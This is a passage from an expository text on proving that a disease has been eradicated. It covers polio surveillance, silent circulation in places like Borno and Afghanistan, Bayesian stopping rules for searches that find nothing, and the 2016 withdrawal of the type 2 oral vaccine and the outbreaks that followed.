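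The benchmark is more informative for large areas than for small ones. A province with a million children should report at least ten cases a year. If cases occur independently at that rate, the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, so a year without a report almost certainly means that surveillance has failed. At the same rate, a district with 50,000 children would average one case every two years and have about a 61% chance of none in a given year, so officials there can learn little from one year without a report.

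National averages can also hide districts with poor surveillance. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* covers 24 countries that the programme treats as priorities for surveillance, of which only 16 met the target for paralysis reports in more than 80% of their districts in 2025. Once a paralysed child is found, a stool sample also has to reach a laboratory in good condition. Of 19 priority countries where polio was spreading, three had final results within the programme's time limit, which was 35 or 46 days depending on whether the country had full laboratory capacity of its own.

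### Sewage and gene sequences

People infected with poliovirus shed it in their stool whether or not they become ill, so testing sewage can reveal infections that a search for paralysis misses. In the first ten months of 2025, Karachi had no wild polio cases, but laboratories kept finding the virus in the city's sewage. Most of these viruses were genetically related, which indicated that polio was still spreading within the city. Across Pakistan that year, laboratories found wild poliovirus in 651 sewage samples, while the virus paralysed 31 children.

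Sewage sampling has its own positive control. Other enteroviruses, the group of gut viruses that includes poliovirus, are common everywhere, so the benchmark is that at least half of the samples from a site should contain one. WHO's African Region had 528 sampling sites in 2025, in areas home to 56% of its people, but only 62 met the benchmark. Finding no poliovirus at the other sites is weaker evidence that it is absent.

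Gene sequencing shows how long the virus has been spreading undetected. Poliovirus accumulates mutations at a fairly steady rate, about 1% a year in the stretch of genetic code that laboratories usually compare. If a new sample differs a lot from its closest known relative, the virus must have passed through many people whom surveillance missed. The programme calls such a sample an *orphan virus*. Laboratories found 204 orphan viruses in the African Region between 2022 and early November 2025, most of them in Nigeria and Chad.

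An orphan virus is evidence of *silent circulation*, transmission that continues without detected cases. For example, Indonesia's health authorities closed an outbreak of vaccine-derived polio in late 2023, and a related virus appeared in Papua New Guinea in 2025. It had changed so much that it must have been circulating for a long time. Sequencing can therefore expose a gap in surveillance, but only after someone has found the virus again.

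### Borno and the certification of Africa

Surveillance can miss a virus for years in places that health workers cannot reach, as happened with polio in Nigeria. When WHO took the country off the list of endemic countries in September 2015, its last known wild case was from July 2014. In August 2016 Nigeria reported new cases in the north-eastern state of Borno, where the armed group Boko Haram had cut off large areas from health workers. Four children developed paralysis from wild virus that year. The closest known relative of the virus had been found in Borno in 2011, so it had been circulating there undetected for about five years.

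Nigeria had been reporting plenty of paralysis cases from areas that health workers could reach. Those reports showed that surveillance worked there, but gave no information about the parts of Borno that health workers could not reach. Under a rule of two years without a case, like the one for smallpox, Nigeria would have come within weeks of being accepted as free of wild polio. After the discovery, the programme sent vaccinators with military escorts to reach children and used satellite images to identify which unreachable settlements were still inhabited.

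Nigeria had no wild polio cases after 2016, and an independent commission certified the African Region free of wild polio on 25 August 2020. When congratulating the region that October, WHO's leaders also warned that vaccine-derived virus was still spreading, according to WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*.

Wild virus reached Africa again within about a year. It paralysed a girl in Malawi in late 2021 and eight children in neighbouring Mozambique in 2022. Sequencing linked the virus to Pakistan, so the outbreak was imported and did not show that the certificate was wrong. Health authorities declared it over in 2024.

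The global commission still considers the African Region free of continuing wild transmission, partly because surveillance there keeps finding vaccine-derived virus, which causes the same paralysis, and should therefore find wild virus too. This is another positive control, and a strong one because it tests the whole process from the paralysed child to the laboratory. Like the paralysis benchmark in Borno, it provides no information about people whom surveillance doesn't reach.

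### The untested samples from Afghanistan

In a more recent failure, samples could not reach the laboratory. Afghanistan sends its stool and sewage samples to a WHO reference laboratory in Islamabad, Pakistan. The shipments stopped on 12 October 2025, when the land border between the two countries closed. Health workers in Afghanistan continued to find paralysed children and collect samples, which piled up untested.

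As a result, the official case count for 2025 stayed low for months. In a bulletin for the week ending 11 January 2026, WHO (2026) still listed nine Afghan cases, the same number as in late October. By 8 March WHO had raised the figure to 20, including four newly confirmed cases in children who had become paralysed between 27 October and 21 November. At the end of March WHO put the total at 21.

| Date of count | Afghan cases in 2025 | Pakistani cases in 2025 | Total |
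|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| 11 January 2026 | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| 8 March 2026 | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| 30 March 2026 | 21 | 31 | 52 |

The backlog probably explains most of the increase, since Pakistan's count changed by only one. Afghanistan had 25 cases in 2024, so its apparent fall of 64% was actually 16%. In the meantime, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had cited a global total of 41 cases for 2025 as evidence of progress in a speech to WHO's Executive Board, according to EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026). That was the best number available, but anyone using it needed to know that a large share of Afghan samples was missing.

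The usual benchmarks barely showed the problem. Afghanistan was still reporting enough paralysis cases to meet them, and in November 2025 the global commission called surveillance in both countries high-quality, though it expressed concern about the halted shipments. A case count, whether zero or nine, needs to be reported with the number of samples still untested.

### Who declares the end of polio

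Polio certification has three levels. A national committee reviews the evidence from its country, and a commission for each of WHO's six regions judges whether the region is free of wild poliovirus. The chairs of the six regional commissions make up the global commission, which will decide whether the world is free of it. Every region has been certified except the Eastern Mediterranean, which includes Afghanistan and Pakistan. The commissioners do not run the vaccination campaigns, but they depend on data from the people who do, and WHO provides their secretariat.

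Certified regions will have to show that they are still free of wild virus and would have detected it if it had returned. The global commission plans to tell them what evidence they will need. The Americas stopped wild transmission more than 30 years ago, and the commission worries that surveillance in Haiti, Suriname and Argentina is now too weak to rule out missed transmission.

The commission's independence matters because the programme has repeatedly set dates it could not meet. In January 2023 the target was to eradicate wild polio by the end of that year (WHO, *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2023). By July 2024 the programme was aiming for certification by 2026 (WHO, *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2024). By October 2025 the date had moved to 2027 (WHO, *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR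 Emergency Committee*).

The programme's action plan for 2026 called for an end to wild transmission in Afghanistan and Pakistan that year. In November 2025 the global commission judged this "highly unlikely", citing extensive transmission throughout Pakistan and in southern Afghanistan. It added that even if the programme met the target, certification could not come before 2029, because it normally follows three years without a detection. The programme did not change its goal, and in January 2026 WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* still gave that year as the target.

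The commission was right to be doubtful. Wild polio fell from 99 cases in 2024 to 52 in 2025, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative and WHO, but the number has risen again in 2026. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan health authorities attribute the increase to the large numbers of refugees returning from Pakistan. Pakistan announced its twelfth case of the year on 4 December, in a district where insecurity has kept vaccinators from reaching some children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

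Together the two countries have had at least 54 cases, already more than in 2025, and the Afghan figure is six weeks older than the Pakistani one. The 2026 target is now out of reach in practice, and every further year of transmission delays the earliest possible certificate by a year. Polio has been an international health emergency since WHO declared it one on 5 May 2014. In May 2026 WHO's Director-General again extended the officially temporary recommendations that accompany this status, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status*.

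### Incentives to hide cases, to finish and to carry on

People who search for a disease may have reasons not to find it. In Indonesia, local officials concealed smallpox cases because they feared punishment for failing to control the disease. In several areas of India, superiors took a reported case as proof that the responsible health officer had vaccinated carelessly, and transferred or otherwise punished him. Such punishment lowers the sensitivity of surveillance while making the official figures look better. The rewards for reporting partly remedied this by making it clear that the government wanted to hear about cases. Junior staff who wanted the money could also bypass officers who kept quiet.

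Managers, by contrast, want to announce success. Although WHO left the smallpox verdict to independent scientists, it told the public in advance that it expected to declare eradication on 26 October 1979, exactly two years after the last natural case. The commissions in the Horn of Africa finished in time for a ceremony on that day. The evidence was good and the verdict was correct, but a fixed date puts pressure on assessors who might want a few more months.

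Governments also tend to lose interest once a disease seems to have gone. Indonesia's government was reluctant to continue active smallpox surveillance, and WHO had to persuade it. Health administrators in countries long free of the disease saw certification as a low priority. The polio programme now has a similar problem with funding. Its budget target for 2026 is about 780 million US dollars, and the global commission worries that falling funds will weaken surveillance. Such cuts reduce the number of detected cases whether or not they affect the number of infections.

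People who work on an eradication campaign can lose their jobs when it succeeds. Britain faced this problem with the coypu, a large South American rodent that had escaped from fur farms and was damaging crops and river banks in eastern England. Trappers would be out of work once they had caught every coypu, so they had a reason to leave a few alive. When the government began an eradication campaign in 1981, it set a ten-year limit and promised its 24 trappers a bonus of up to three times their annual salary if they finished in time. It announced success in January 1989.

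The bonus gave the trappers a reason to finish, whereas a payment for each animal would have rewarded them for keeping a breeding population alive. But the bonus also gave them a reason to claim they had finished when they hadn't, so someone who would not receive the money had to check. By contrast, WHO's 1,000-dollar reward for a smallpox case paid anyone who could prove that the campaign was not over.

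## From silence to probability: how long without a detection is enough

WHO required two years without a known case of smallpox, and the polio commissions traditionally required three years without wild virus. Whether such a period is long enough depends on the probability that the target is still present after repeated searches have found nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, gives that probability from the sensitivity of the searches and the probability, before they began, that the target remained.

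### Updating on a silent search

Let π be the *prior*, the probability before the searches begin that the target is still present, and let *s* be the sensitivity of each search. Assume for now that the searches produce no false positives, and that each search has the same chance of detecting a target that is present, even if earlier searches missed it.

There are two ways to get *n* silent searches in a row. The target may be present and every search may miss it, which has probability π(1 − *s*)ⁿ. Or the target may be absent, which has probability 1 − π, and then every search is bound to find nothing. The probability that the target is still present is the share of the total that comes from the missed target:

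P(present | *n* silent searches) = π(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [π(1 − *s*)ⁿ + (1 − π)].

Suppose the prior probability that the target is present is 0.5 and each yearly search has a sensitivity of 0.8. If the target is present, the probability that three searches in a row miss it is 0.2³ = 0.008. After three searches with no detection, the probability that it is still present is therefore 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.5), or about 0.8%. With a prior of 0.9, it would be 6.7%, so two people who agree about the quality of the searches can still disagree about whether to stop.

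In *A Framework to Assess Poliovirus Elimination from Clinical and Environmental Surveillance Data* (2023), the epidemiologist Kathleen O'Reilly applied this kind of updating to wild polio in Afghanistan and Pakistan. She estimated the monthly chance of detecting the virus if at least one person in 100,000 was infected in a single district. It was 2% if health workers looked only for paralysed children and 19% if laboratories also tested sewage. Starting from a prior of 50%, she found that two years of searching with both methods and finding nothing gave good confidence that the virus was absent. With her figures, the formula gives a 0.6% chance that the virus is still present after those two years, but 38% if health workers had looked only for paralysis. She warned against taking the exact sensitivities literally, and noted that the prior has a big effect on the result and nobody knows what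 it should be.

### Places that no search reaches

The formula assumes that every search has a fresh chance of finding the target. This is false if the target is somewhere the searchers never go. Suppose there is a 5% chance, *u*, that a surviving target is only in such places. The probability that *n* searches all miss a surviving target is then *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ. After three searches it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, and the probability that the target is still present is 0.0576 / 1.0576, or about 5.4%.

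| Silent searches | Target probably present, if all places are within reach | The same, if 5% of possible remnants are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 4.8% |

The right-hand column never falls below π*u* / (π*u* + 1 − π), which here is about 4.8%, because more searches of the same kind shrink (1 − *s*)ⁿ but do not change *u*. By the third search, unreachable places account for 87% of the remaining probability. Only a search that reaches some of these places, or other evidence about them, can lower the minimum. Halving the unreachable share to 2.5% would roughly halve the minimum, to 2.4%.

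Similarly, an agent searching for a leaked password knows no more about the folders it cannot open after a thousand empty results than it did after the first.

### The rule of three

A silent search can also put an upper limit on how common something is, without any prior. Suppose a fraction *p* of houses contains a case, and a team that never overlooks one visits *n* houses at random. The chance that it finds nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give the team a 5% chance of finding nothing is the solution of

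(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After zero events in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. A team that finds no case in 300 houses can put the limit at 1%.

That is a weak result for an eradication campaign. In a country with a million houses, 1% is 10,000 houses. The team would have to visit 950,000 houses to have a 95% chance of finding a single remaining case. Campaigns can manage with fewer visits because a virus like polio can't stay in one house for years. It has to keep infecting new people, and each infection is another chance to detect it.

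By the rule of three, if a fraction *p* of infections causes paralysis, about 3/*p* infections are needed for a 95% chance of at least one paralysed person. *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019) puts *p* for wild poliovirus among people with no immunity at about 1 in 200 for type 1, 1 in 2,000 for type 2 and 1 in 1,000 for type 3. The other figures in the table follow from these ratios.

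| Wild virus | Infections per case of paralysis | Infections needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Chance that 1,000 infections paralyse nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 200 | about 600 | 0.7% |
| Type 2 | 2,000 | about 6,000 | 61% |
| Type 3 | 1,000 | about 3,000 | 37% |

If nobody has become paralysed, a chain of 1,000 type 1 infections is very unlikely, but a chain of 1,000 type 2 infections could easily have happened. A year without paralysis is therefore much better evidence that type 1 is gone than that type 2 is. Yet the polio programme used the same waiting period for all three types, and a 2022 report from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative acknowledges that nobody had tested that period against their different ratios of infections to paralytic cases.

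### Where polio's three years came from

Certifiers know how many months have passed without a case, but not how many infections may have occurred in that time. To estimate the second from the first, they need a model of how the virus spreads. Most later work builds on the model in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (Eichner and Dietz, 1996). They simulated random transmission in a population of 200,000 in a fairly poor country and related the time since the last case to whether infections were continuing. The model assumed that everyone mixed evenly and that surveillance found every paralysed person.

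To calculate the probability of silent circulation after, say, 24 months without a case, the modellers run the simulation many times, collect every case-free stretch of that length, and find the share in which the virus was still circulating. This is the probability that Bayes' rule gives, with the simulated history in place of a chosen prior.

After two years without a case, the probability of continuing infections could still be as high as 38%. The silent period had to exceed three years before Eichner and Dietz could be 95% certain that the virus had died out locally. After five years the probability of silent transmission was still between 0.1% and 1%.

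The three-year wait is older than Eichner and Dietz's paper, which O'Reilly credits with it. The Americas had been certified in 1994, after three years without wild virus. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the officials who set the period there drew on experience with smallpox and added time to allow for infections without paralysis. The number had little scientific basis, but later modelling indicated that it was probably right. Eichner and Dietz gave the rule a justification that assumes surveillance misses nobody who is paralysed.

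### Imperfect surveillance and the last reservoirs

Later modellers dropped that condition and replaced the imaginary population with real places. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, modelled northern India, north-western Nigeria, an outbreak in Tajikistan and the wild virus that Israel found in its sewage in 2013. If surveillance caught every case, it took from six months to three years to be 95% confident that circulation had stopped, depending on the place and the virus type. The wait could be longer with imperfect surveillance and shorter with sensitive sewage testing.

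Much of the variation came from immunity. An outbreak grows and soon paralyses somebody if each infected person infects clearly more than one other, and it dies out quickly if that number is clearly below one. The longest silences occur when the number stays close to one, because the virus neither spreads enough to be noticed nor disappears. A vaccination campaign that is almost good enough can produce the most misleading silence. In Tajikistan, where many cases appeared quickly and the response was rapid, the model gave a 95% chance that transmission had ended within four months of the last detected case.

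Groups that health workers hardly reach are a harder problem. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled a million people, a tenth of whom were poorly vaccinated. Surveillance found 95% of cases in the general population and a smaller share in the poorly vaccinated group. When that group had a fifth of its contacts with outsiders, its infections spread to the general population, and surveillance there detected them. When the group was completely isolated and surveillance found only one in ten of its cases, it took almost six years to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone. For an isolated group of 50,000 instead of 100,000, it took about nine years. They left out an isolated group with no surveillance at all, the extreme case of the floor in the earlier calculation, because nobody could ever detect the virus there.

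Gaps this long between reported cases have occurred in practice. Wild type 3 poliovirus reappeared in Sudan and Chad in 2004 after no cases were reported there from 1997 to 2003.

Nigeria shows how a careful estimate can go wrong. In *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, Famulare (2015) estimated an 84% probability that the country was free of wild type 1 in March 2015, eight months after its last known case. If no case appeared, the probability would reach 93% by the end of the year, even if surveillance found only half of all cases. But the virus had survived in Borno. Famulare had assumed that the location of infected people didn't matter because surveillance would find cases everywhere in proportion to its sensitivity. That assumption failed, although a 7% risk can also come true when nobody has made a mistake.

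Missing half the cases everywhere is less of a problem than missing every case in half the country. If each case has an even chance of detection, the chance of missing five in a row is about 3%, but five hundred can go undetected if they all occur where nobody is looking. Famulare was more accurate about the other viruses. He put the probability that wild type 3 was gone at over 99%. He also judged that vaccine-derived type 2 was probably still spreading in Nigeria, and a sewage sample and a new case soon confirmed this.

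His estimate for Africa as a whole was lower than for Nigeria alone because Somalia's last case was also recent. Each country had about an 84% chance of being free of the virus, so the chance that both were free was 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. A global certificate requires every possible refuge to be empty. If there are ten refuges and each is 99% certain to be empty, there is still almost a 10% chance that at least one is not.

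### Small populations

A small isolated group has few cases, so a period without detections is more likely, but the virus also runs out of people to infect. In 10,000 simulations by Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues of an unvaccinated town of 1,000 people, the virus never lasted longer than 16 months. With 10,000 people it was still circulating after ten years in 3% of runs, and with 50,000 people in 88%. The most dangerous size is around 20,000, where the virus can persist and still cause few cases. Even at that size, it took only about two and a half years without a detection to be 95% confident that the virus was gone, if surveillance found every case. If surveillance found one case in ten, it took as much as nine years.

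A 2017 model by Vallejo and colleagues had given a more alarming result, a 22% chance of at least three years between successive cases in a population of 10,000, even with perfect surveillance. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson rebuilt the model but could not reproduce its figures in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (2018). In scenarios where Vallejo and colleagues had found a gap that long in about 13% of the runs with more than one case, the rebuilt model gave 5–6%. The original team had run each scenario only 1,000 times, too few for stable estimates of a rare event. They had also separately corrected an error that made transmission unrealistically intense.

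The two teams were also calculating different things. Vallejo and colleagues estimated how often a three-year gap occurs when the virus is known to be circulating. A commission needs the reverse, the probability that the virus is circulating given a three-year gap. Suppose a circulating virus has a 5% chance of going undetected for three years. Three years without a detection would then lower a prior probability of circulation of 50% to 4.8%, and a prior of 90% to 31%. Anyone who reads the 5% as the remaining risk implicitly assumes a prior of about 50%.

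### Waning immunity

People who have recovered from polio or received the oral vaccine stay protected against paralysis, but their protection against infection fades, so they can catch the virus again and pass it on without anyone becoming paralysed. In *Dynamics affecting the risk of silent circulation*, Koopman, Henry and colleagues (2017) used a simplified model of a million people to study how this affects the silent period. Past a certain threshold, reinfections could keep the virus circulating at a low level for more than three years. The risk was greatest where the virus spreads easily and vaccination had been inadequate for many years, as in the places where polio has lasted longest.

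Koopman and colleagues also found that a model with long silent circulation and one without it could fit the same record of paralysed patients. Better reporting of paralysis would not settle which model was correct, because reinfections do not cause paralysis. They proposed analysing paralysis and sewage data together. They built their model to explore a mechanism, and it does not estimate the risk in any particular country, but it shows that the sensitivity of a search can depend on biology that the searchers have not measured.

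The injected vaccine has a similar effect. It prevents paralysis but not always infection. Badizadegan and Thompson (2025) point out in *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* that its wider use therefore lengthens the expected time between cases while the virus is still spreading.

### From a fixed wait to a flexible one

In 2021 the global polio commission asked whether certification needed three years without a detection. Three modelling groups, working independently with data from Afghanistan and Pakistan, found that a shorter period could be justified if surveillance was good enough. In June 2022 the commission replaced the fixed period with a flexible one of at least two years. It will also consider the quality of surveillance, the groups that surveillance reaches poorly or not at all, and genetic evidence about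 the last chains of transmission.

Three years is therefore no longer a requirement. A flexible period also rewards better surveillance. O'Reilly objected that a fixed wait gives countries no incentive to improve it, since they have to wait three years anyway. She estimated that adding 40 sewage sites in high-risk districts of Afghanistan and Pakistan would raise the monthly chance of detection from 19% to 37% and give good confidence within about a year. Sampling the existing sites weekly instead of fortnightly would have little effect.

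### When another search costs more than it is worth

None of these models determines how much confidence is enough. Ecologists who remove invasive plants have the same problem, and it is harder for them because seeds can lie in the soil for years. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, call the idea of being sure that a plant is gone "fanciful". Managers had usually declared success ad hoc, or after the time seeds were thought to survive, or once the probability that the plant remained fell below an arbitrary 5% or 1%. Regan and colleagues proposed stopping when the expected costs of continuing to look outweigh the expected benefits, and calculated how many years of surveys that find no plants would minimise the total expected cost.

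In its simplest form, the rule is to stop after *n* silent searches if

*c* > *P*ₙ × *s*ₙ₊₁ × *L*.

Here *c* is the cost of the next search, *P*ₙ is the probability that the target is still present, and *s*ₙ₊₁ is the chance that the next search would find the target if it is present. *L* is the loss that finding it now would prevent. The right-hand side is the expected loss that the next search prevents.

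In the earlier example with every place within reach, suppose that a search costs 50,000 dollars and a missed remnant would cause 10 million dollars of avoidable damage. After three silent searches, a fourth would prevent an expected loss of 0.0079 × 0.8 × 10 million, or about 63,000 dollars, so it is worth doing. If the fourth is also silent, a fifth would prevent only about 13,000 dollars of expected loss, so the manager should stop.

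If 5% of the possible remnants are again out of reach, the probability that the target remains after three searches is almost seven times as high. But a fourth search of the same kind is worth slightly less than before, about 57,000 dollars, because most of the remaining risk is in places it doesn't cover. The manager should again stop this kind of search after the fourth. A search that covered the unreached places with the same sensitivity would be worth up to about 380,000 dollars. A large remaining doubt can therefore be a strong reason to pay for a different search, even though it doesn't by itself justify repeating the same one.

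The calculation needs estimates that may be hard to get. *P*ₙ depends on how easily surveyors detect the plant and how long it persists. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* instead proposes inferring the probability of presence from the pattern of past sightings. *L* is even harder to estimate if it includes paralysed children.

For polio, waiting also harms people, because the oral vaccine stays in use. Kalkowska and colleagues cited an estimate in 2015 that the vaccine paralysed 300 to 500 people a year worldwide, not counting outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues argue that health authorities should accept less confidence and certify sooner if they could control a later outbreak without returning to the oral vaccine. If they could not, the loss from a mistake would be much larger and the wait should be longer.

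### Choosing a threshold

If every search can miss, (1 − *s*)ⁿ is above zero for any finite *n*. As long as the prior is also above zero, the probability that the target has gone stays below one, and the places that searches can't reach limit how close it can get. Only a complete search with a test that never fails can bring it to one.

Anyone who declares the work finished has therefore accepted some probability of being wrong. With a prior of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.8 and every place within reach, searchers who accept a 5% chance that a remnant survives can stop after two searches that find nothing. A threshold of 1% requires three such searches, and one in a million requires nine. If 5% of possible remnants are out of reach, they need four searches to get below 5% and can never get below 1%. With a threshold of zero, they could never stop, and the same remaining doubt might keep an expected-utility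 maximiser working.

The right threshold depends on the harm of stopping too early and the cost of carrying on, so it cannot be determined from the evidence alone. The polio commission's 2022 recommendation sets a minimum of two years but no maximum probability of error, so the commission's members will have to decide how much doubt to accept when the time comes.

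## Methods that create new risks: the 2016 polio vaccine withdrawal and other cases

In September 2015 the global polio commission concluded that wild type 2 poliovirus was gone, and no later detection has contradicted that conclusion. But type 2 virus descended from the oral vaccine still circulates, and it has paralysed thousands of children since then. A campaign may therefore have to continue even when it is right that its original target has disappeared.

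### How the vaccine virus regains its strength

The oral vaccine contains live poliovirus weakened by only a few mutations. Poliovirus makes many errors when it copies its genes and cannot correct them, so it can lose those mutations within weeks as it multiplies in a child's gut.

An outbreak also requires the virus to keep spreading to people who aren't immune. A poor vaccination campaign makes this easier, because it releases live virus among children it has failed to protect.

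### The case for withdrawal

Laboratories last detected wild type 2 poliovirus in 1999, but the standard oral vaccine still contained live type 2 virus along with types 1 and 3. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, reports in *OPV Cessation* that the type 2 component caused over 90% of the cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks and up to 38% of the cases in which the vaccine paralysed a recipient or a close contact.

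Health officials decided to replace the vaccine everywhere with one containing only types 1 and 3. All countries had to change at about the same time because children born after the change would have no gut immunity to type 2, and vaccine virus from a country still using the old vaccine could spread among them.

The plan made the withdrawal depend on a list of conditions. GPEI later commissioned two outside specialists to compare these conditions with what happened. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) reports the results. The table draws on this evaluation and on a draft annex to it, GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations*.

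| Condition | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 eradicated | Confirmation by the global commission | Met in September 2015 |
| No persistent vaccine-derived type 2 virus | No lineage circulating for six months or more | One known outbreak, in Borno, reported in April 2016; others undetected |
| Surveillance | Able to detect vaccine-derived virus | Seven undetected chains of transmission at the time |
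| Emergency stock of type 2 vaccine | 750 million doses in the initial plan | 519 million doses |
| Injected vaccine | At least one routine dose in every country using the oral vaccine | About half the necessary supply; 20 countries introduced it late |
| Old vaccine destroyed | No stocks left after three months | Several countries still had some |

The draft annex marks the second condition as not met because of the Borno outbreak, but the final evaluation calls it largely met because countries had stopped every other known outbreak. Under the plan, a persistent outbreak detected between March and September 2015 would have delayed the withdrawal until at least April 2017, but there was no rule for one detected in the last six months before the withdrawal.

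By 2015 officials also knew there would not be enough injected vaccine. They had made a sufficient supply a prerequisite for the withdrawal, but went ahead anyway. Postponing it would have meant more paralysis from the old vaccine, so their choice may have been defensible, but a prerequisite gives little protection if officials can waive it without an agreed alternative.

### Two weeks in April, then eight years of outbreaks

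Over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories recalled the old vaccine and introduced the new one. According to early evaluations, the withdrawal had succeeded and countries had largely met the conditions. In the first two years, only four countries had type 2 infections.

Those low numbers were weak evidence of success, because most children still had some immunity from the old vaccine. As that immunity faded and more children were born without it, outbreaks grew. The yearly totals below come from Rotary's *Polio Position 07 October 2025* (2025) up to 2022 and from *Global Circulating Vaccine-derived Poliovirus (cVDPV)* (2026) after that.

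| Year | Cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 | 96 |
| 2018 | 71 |
| 2019 | 366 |
| 2020 | 1,079 |
| 2021 | 671 |
| 2022 | 687 |
| 2023 | 396 |
| 2024 | 448 |
| 2025 | 227 |
| 2026, to 29 July | 65 |

Between January 2010 and April 2016, 15 countries had a total of 318 such cases. In the eight years after the withdrawal, the virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI spent more than 1.8 billion US dollars responding to outbreaks. About one infection in 2,000 causes paralysis, so these cases imply more than six million infections. Molodecky and Sutter concluded that "the switch was a failure" and that it had to be judged by its outcome, however impressive the effort.

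### Why the outbreaks continued

Vaccine-derived virus was already spreading undetected in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines before the withdrawal, and in Somalia it has continued for about ten years. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, officials had gone nearly a year without a campaign using type 2 vaccine. They then held two national rounds in March and April 2016 to raise immunity in time, which was one of the conditions for withdrawal. Molodecky and Sutter blame this rush for leaving immunity too low and starting new chains of infection, which the conditions were supposed to prevent.

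They nevertheless consider undetected circulation a contributing factor and mainly blame the response to outbreaks. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their early outbreaks with large, repeated campaigns. Nigeria and the Congo did not, and the virus spread from them to their neighbours.

The original guidelines called for at least five rounds of vaccination in an outbreak, each aimed at two million people or more. By mid-2017 the programme had halved both numbers because of shortages. In the fourth year after the withdrawal, 42% of detections were in areas that recent campaigns in the same country had left out, while 26% were in areas those campaigns had covered. The small size of the campaigns was therefore a bigger problem that year than their quality. Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth, but the programme used about 110 million doses of type 2 vaccine in both years.

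More vaccine was hard to get because manufacturers had stopped producing the type 2 component, partly to comply with rules on containing the virus. This also made it harder to bring back the old vaccine. The programme had made the withdrawal difficult to reverse before knowing whether it had worked.

Molodecky and Sutter also criticise GPEI's leaders for failing to recognise how serious the outbreaks had become. The plan did not define failure or schedule a review. WHO replaced the head of its polio programme in December 2014 and again in early 2016, so the officials who had to judge the results took over without guidance on when to change course. GPEI did not commission the formal evaluation until August 2023. A review after two or three years might have prompted larger campaigns before the virus became established in so many places.

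Egypt shows how much routine vaccination could have helped. More than 95% of its children received routine vaccines, and it had no cases of paralysis even though sewage tests found type 2 virus across the country for about two years. The Congo, where routine coverage was as low as 38%, had more than 700 cases. Widespread injected vaccination gave Egypt time to stop the outbreak, but because it prevented paralysis, the outbreak would have gone unnoticed without sewage testing.

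### How the response started new outbreaks

The injected vaccine cannot start an outbreak, but it was scarce and does less to stop transmission than the live vaccine. Health workers therefore used live type 2 vaccine to fight outbreaks that the same vaccine had originally caused. Each campaign protected the children it reached but also released more vaccine virus, which could spread to children it had missed. In some places the virus regained its virulence and caused another outbreak, which required another campaign.

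A simple calculation shows when such a process ends. Suppose that the response to each outbreak starts an average of *k* new ones. One initial outbreak then leads to an expected total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*), if *k* is below one.

If *k* is 0.5, the total is two outbreaks, and if *k* is 0.9, it is ten. If *k* is one or more, the total has no limit. Poor campaigns raise *k* because they leave more children unprotected near the released virus. Delay also raises it, because the number of children without gut immunity to type 2 grows every year.

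Between the withdrawal and 2024, laboratories identified 26 lineages of vaccine-derived type 2 virus in the Congo, 22 of which came from vaccine used inside the country. Nigeria had 14, all from its own vaccine use. It stopped 12 of them, but one that appeared in July 2020 has caused more than 760 cases across 15 countries. More than 60% of the countries that stopped an outbreak later had another.

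The planners' forecast left out the outbreaks that the emergency vaccine would itself cause. It predicted about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer in each later year, which roughly matched the number caused by vaccine given before April 2016. But the planners based the emergency stock on the same forecast, so they didn't plan for the vaccine needed to fight the additional outbreaks.

### What the newer vaccine changed

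In 2021 the programme began using a modified type 2 vaccine, called nOPV2, whose genes are more stable. The Rwanda Biomedical Centre's *Recommendation on the use of nOPV2* (2023) describes it as substantially less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis. Some countries had postponed campaigns while they waited for it, which gave existing outbreaks more time to spread.

The risk is lower but not zero. By May 2024, laboratories had traced at least 15 new lineages in ten countries to the newer vaccine, and these had caused 94 cases of paralysis. GPEI put the vaccine's use at over 1.2 billion doses, or roughly one detected lineage for every 80 million doses. In the calculation above, the newer vaccine lowers *k*. It can't stop the older lineages unless campaigns reach enough children, and Molodecky and Sutter consider continuing transmission a bigger problem than new lineages.

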